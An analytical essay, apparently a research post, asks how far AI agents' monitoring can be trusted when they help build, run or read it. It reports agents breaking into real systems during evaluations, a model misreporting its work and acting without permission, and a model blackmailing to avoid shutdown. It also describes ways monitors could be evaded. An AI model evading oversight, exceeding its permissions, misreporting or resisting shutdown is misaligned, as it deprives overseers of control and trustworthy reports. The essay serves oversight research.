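The METR staff member's three-week exercise is the most direct outside test of this monitoring. The staff member found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as those the company already knew about. Mowshowitz at first took this as good news, then changed his mind because it means Anthropic had already found the worst known weaknesses and not yet removed them. The exercise tested the monitoring of internal agents, so it can't confirm what the company says about the model's permissions or who writes the monitoring code.

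METR has also reviewed some of Anthropic's written arguments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, draws on METR's own measurements of Claude models, the public documents and a confidential supplement. The supplement included an internal review and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. A reviewer with such material can catch bad reasoning and inconsistent figures, but still depends on Anthropic to choose and report the evidence.

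The August report had less outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review but did not, according to Mowshowitz. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that in the August report the company, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

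During evaluations run in other organisations' environments, Claude models broke into real systems outside the test. The earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office that relies on Anthropic's own answers. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its systems would ever have caught the incidents on their own.

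That may be too strong, since an employee could have come across one of the records by chance. But Anthropic had said in April that its automated monitoring did not cover most evaluations, and that it logged them for later investigation. As with the FBI's log of Hanssen's searches, the evidence survived, but nobody had a reason to read it until information came from another source. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents, and that it planned an independent review by METR.

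## Does the insider pattern hold for AI systems?

AI agents have some of the access that helped Hanssen, Tipton and Leeson avoid detection. It takes a longer argument to show that this makes their monitoring less trustworthy:

1. AI systems have access to their own monitoring.
2. Some of them would use that access to avoid detection.
3. They could do so without anyone noticing.
4. The remedies for human insiders rely on independent checkers, and checkers become less independent as AI does more of the checking.

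If all four premises hold, a favourable monitoring result deserves less trust as AI systems gain more access to the monitoring. This could be true even if every current model is harmless.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is misaligned, and its monitoring catches a misaligned model 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the monitoring finds nothing, the chance of misalignment falls to 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. If the model's access to the monitoring has cut the catch rate to 50%, the chance falls only to about 5.3%. At a catch rate of 10%, it falls to 9.1%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. An alarm is still informative, because a model trying to avoid detection would have no reason to set one off. In practice, the developer has to estimate the catch rate from tests, which models may also have helped to write.

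### Withholding access

Anthropic chose to let Claude debug its own tests. A developer could instead have people write the monitoring, keep agents away from the logs, and store descriptions of the monitoring where no agent can open them. OpenAI took some steps in this direction after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company isolated untrusted code, tightened network restrictions, and reduced standing privileges (the permissions an account holds all the time).

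These restrictions have drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledged that meeting its new standards had taken substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its research. It also expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and a model needs access to a system to defend it.

A developer that used AI less would probably also fall behind. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered both figures very uncertain, and they cover far more than work on monitoring. Still, they suggest why a company might hesitate to take tasks away from its models.

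A developer can refuse to let an agent alter monitoring records without losing much, because few jobs require an agent to delete the record of its own actions. It is harder to refuse to let an agent build or run the monitoring, because writing code and reading records are the work that developers want models to take over.

OpenAI's new monitoring is an example. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a word or piece of a word, and pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a critical breach, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing used for the activity it monitors. Replacing the automated investigators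 with people would presumably cost far more and take longer.

The first premise therefore seems secure for access to build and run the monitoring. How far it holds for access to alter the monitoring depends on how careful each developer is.

### Rule-breaking and hidden goals

An insider with access may never misuse it. Developers say their models sometimes break rules to finish a task, but that they have found no sign of consistent hidden goals. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release, fits this description. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead without permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe. This is more like an employee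 who cuts corners and covers it up than like Philby, who served one hidden purpose for decades.

The evidence that a model has no hidden goals comes partly from monitoring that a model with hidden goals would try to deceive. But if every clean result counts as a successful deception, nothing could refute the suspicion. It is more useful to ask where a hidden goal would have shown up and whether anybody looked there. The FBI task force that found no Soviet spy in 1987 hadn't investigated the employees who knew about the lost sources, so anyone who read its methods could have seen that its finding was weak evidence.

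Tests designed to provoke hidden scheming haven't settled the matter either. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many of them for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In one well-known experiment, an Anthropic model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to stop him shutting it down. The researchers had tried repeatedly to produce blackmail, and defended this as a way to show what a model can do in particular circumstances. That seems reasonable, but the result is little evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone unprompted.

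However, the second premise doesn't require hidden goals. An agent trying only to finish its task has a reason to get around a monitor in its way, or to give a false account of what it did. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been trying only to learn how the test's scorer worked. So there is good evidence that some models would use access to the monitoring to complete a task.

Evasion of this kind should be easier to catch than Philby's. Each agent acts to complete its own task, probably with little concern for what happens afterwards, and many agents doing this will leave many traces. But a model with a lasting hidden goal could wait until it was safe to act. Current evidence doesn't show that such a model exists, and we can't infer much from it about whether the monitoring would find one.

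### Logs, replays and copies

A developer can investigate an AI model in ways the FBI could never investigate Hanssen. The developer can record every command the model runs and every word it writes. The developer can also keep an exact copy of the model, put the copy back in the same situation, and change one detail, such as whether a file mentions the monitoring, to see whether the model behaves differently.

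Repetition makes this powerful. If a model would misbehave in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 300 independent reruns is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

or 95%. The classifiers that read a model's internal activity are another advantage, because they don't depend on what it chooses to write. Once somebody suspects a model, it should usually be easier to establish what it did, and perhaps why, than it would be with a person.

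But somebody has to suspect it first, and there is far too much activity for people to read. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic says its agents' combined working hours passed those of its human staff in March 2026. By August, the agents that individual employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Human attention already limited ordinary work, since agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. A company in this position will have models read most of the logs, which gives those models continuous access to them.

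Even the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack relied on AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site, according to Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They acknowledged in their report that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, and that the agents' judgement and reliability were significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones's parent company has sued OpenAI, but these admissions come from the investigators.

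Replays are also less informative if the model can tell it is in one. Suppose the model in the example recognises 99 reruns out of 100 as tests and behaves well in those 99. The chance of seeing any misbehaviour in 300 reruns then falls from 95% to about 3%. Even without deliberate deception, a model's behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, made this point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

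The objection therefore defeats a strong version of the third premise, that a model could hide its conduct even from someone looking for it. It is less effective against the weaker claim that a model's conduct could go unnoticed in a complete log for months because nobody had a reason to examine it, as happened with both Hanssen and Claude.

### Knowledge from training

Hanssen had to search the FBI's files to find out what it knew, and the searches incriminated him. A model that learned about its monitoring during training can use that knowledge without opening a file, so an audit log has no search to record. The model's written reasoning may or may not mention the monitoring.

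This is not quite reading access by the definition used for human insiders. The model is more like the employee who learned at her induction that hardly anybody reads the logs. Her knowledge was as useful as access only until the company changed its monitoring. But every copy of the model has the same knowledge, whereas the employee would have had to share hers with her colleagues.

Training can teach a model the general rule that monitoring follows, but not which of today's records the reviewers will sample, so random sampling still works against it. Knowledge of what monitors fail to recognise is more dangerous because those weaknesses may last for years.

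Staff can catch an insider who goes looking for the monitoring by planting a *canary*, a decoy that alerts them when somebody reaches it. In October 2026, three US government bodies issued voluntary guidance that suggested using canaries to detect agents outside their intended bounds, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A canary could catch an agent that searches for the monitoring's settings, but not one that already remembers them.

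A developer can instead change the monitoring after collecting the training data, or keep descriptions of the monitoring out of that data. Keeping them out conflicts with the case for openness, but less than it first seems. A future model would gain little from knowing that a company stores its transcripts where nobody can alter them, and much more from a list of the tools that nobody monitors.

Anthropic's models failed to name the worst weaknesses in its monitoring, which is some evidence that training hasn't yet given them much useful knowledge. But each new generation is trained on more recent documents, so a developer would need to repeat the test.

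### Errors that models share

If Claude models write most of Anthropic's code and also check it, the company could have another developer's model do the checking instead. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's public models, and each found faults in the other's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models generally respected the order of priority among their instructions, but were less good at resisting attempts to get around their trained safeguards. On tests for scheming, the Claude models did especially well or especially poorly, depending on the test.

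Such a check is weaker if the two companies' models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on

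0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

or 82% of questions. An older measure, *error consistency*, corrects for this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A score of zero means they agree no more than independent models would. Goel and colleagues refined this into a measure called CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

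They then tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. They took 8,707 exam questions that make sense both with and without multiple-choice options, and put each question to 39 models in both forms. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong from their own knowledge, without an answer key.

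All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct. But the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

Part of the correlation arises because models similar to a good judge also tend to be more accurate. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Squaring those figures shows that similarity still accounted for about 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy left unexplained. The researchers also found that leading models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

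A judge is likely to mark a mistake as correct if it would make the same mistake itself. A monitor could pass a flaw in another model's code for the same reason, without intending to protect anyone. But the nine judges came from four families of open models much weaker than those of 2026, and they were marking exam answers, so we can't use the figures to estimate what share of misconduct two modern monitors would both miss.

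Later studies confirm that models share errors but disagree about whether using a checker from a different developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, and found substantially more correlation between accurate models and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. On that evidence, another company's model is a better checker than one from the same company. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two responses was better, and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

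These results may differ because the tasks do, or because the newer models have converged. The 2026 work also proposes a partial remedy of discounting agreement between judges whose errors tend to coincide. If eight of ten judges prefer a response but three of the eight tend to make the same errors, those three votes might count as only one, reducing the total in favor from eight to six.

AI judges can appear to share an error when the answer key is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found correlated errors between the two kinds. It lists shared assumptions from training, unstated marking conventions, and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data couldn't separate them. If the raters were sometimes wrong, the AI judges were wrong together less often than the figures imply.

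A rival's model still has one clear advantage over a sibling because it has less obvious reason to protect the model it is checking. This makes deliberate shielding less likely but, as with two human reviewers, doesn't remove the blind spots they share.

Human reviewers probably share fewer of a model's mistakes than another model would, so they provide a more independent check. But they can read only a small sample, and they often start from summaries that models wrote. The remaining option is to bring in outsiders, which AI companies promised to do in several ways in the autumn of 2026.

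| Measure | Access to the monitoring that it addresses | State in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Running, and building where they examine the safeguards | Six METR employees in place since October |
| Outside evaluators at OpenAI | Running and building, within agreed limits | Agreements signed with four organisations |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Altering, through protected transcripts, and some reading and building | OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases |
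| External auditor under the White House accord | Mainly running | Voluntary pledge by six companies |

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Such evaluators mostly address running access, because someone outside the company can judge the results of its monitoring.

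Anthropic has gone further in putting this into practice. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

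Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Barings shows why the right to publish matters. Its auditors warned the bank about Leeson's two jobs, but the warning stayed inside the bank and he kept both.

METR has already shown that it will disagree with Anthropic. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR concluded that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it thought a survey in that section was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about the level of risk.

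But redaction can weaken an outside report. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's progress, so readers must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other companies speed up. When outsiders can't show their evidence, the public has to trust them too. METR's report was separate from the embedded team's work, but the same difficulty could arise there.

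Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Yet it will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly as an evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Evaluators with Anthropic's lower tier of access, which is for narrow investigations, also need its approval to publish.

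OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against OpenAI. They will test four claims:

- training didn't encourage subversion
- demanding tests don't bring it out
- models haven't attempted it in internal use
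- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

These claims bear on whether models would evade their monitoring and whether anyone would notice. If the models' reasoning weren't detectable, a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence that they aren't evading monitoring.

METR will look for misbehaviour, including failures that the existing monitors missed, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which addresses building access. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

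Apollo's access at OpenAI is much narrower than an employee's. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. These limits matter because colleagues are often the ones who notice an insider. For example, an analyst walking past Aragoncillo's desk saw something that no auditor had seen.

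OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. It may do so, but Mowshowitz seems right that these agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

### Safety cases before training

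*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still writing the framework.

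A safety case makes the developer state its reasons for thinking a model is safe, which others can then challenge. It doesn't restrict the model's access to anything, and the reasons are only as good as the evidence for them. If that evidence comes from tests the model helped to build, the safety case has the same weakness as the tests.

OpenAI's guidelines for handling evidence are more directly useful. They recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would keep agents from altering the transcripts, so investigators could trust an old one even if the agent later gained wider permissions. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds beyond which they won't proceed. Tracking this shows when a model's knowledge has made the test results less reliable,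 though it doesn't remove that knowledge.

The guidelines are mixed on building access. They call for AI agents to help clean up the training data, alongside manual review. The manual review provides the independence, so that independence depends largely on how much of the data people read.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI said it was also monitoring every internal deployment in which models use tools. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its containment. Models may well be the best available testers, but a misaligned one could find a gap and not report it. OpenAI could partly check for this by planting gaps and seeing whether the models report them.

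OpenAI wrote this account of its own progress, and its own committees oversee the decisions. Transluce's access includes documentation for the safety cases, so at least one outsider should be able to compare some of the claims with the evidence.

### The accord and the agencies' guidance

In late September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, NPR reports. An auditor could help with running access by judging whether the monitoring works. It could also help with building access if the company let it inspect the code.

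The accord is voluntary, and the companies still have considerable control over who examines them and what the examiners see. OpenAI counts its four November agreements towards the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If those agreements are enough, a company can apparently satisfy the accord without giving anyone the access an ordinary employee has.

The US agencies' guidance of 16 October is more specific about what auditors should examine. The agencies recommend that outside auditors assess a company's controls, monitoring and ways of detecting incidents. They also want companies to have shutdown rules for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it, and to confirm that the monitors and logs work before restarting any agents, The Vanguard USA reports. Shutdown rules would make the ability to alter a monitor much less useful to an agent, because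 disabling the monitor would also stop the agent's own work. But the guidance is voluntary too, and a shutdown rule works only if something the agent can't tamper with can detect that the monitor has stopped reporting.
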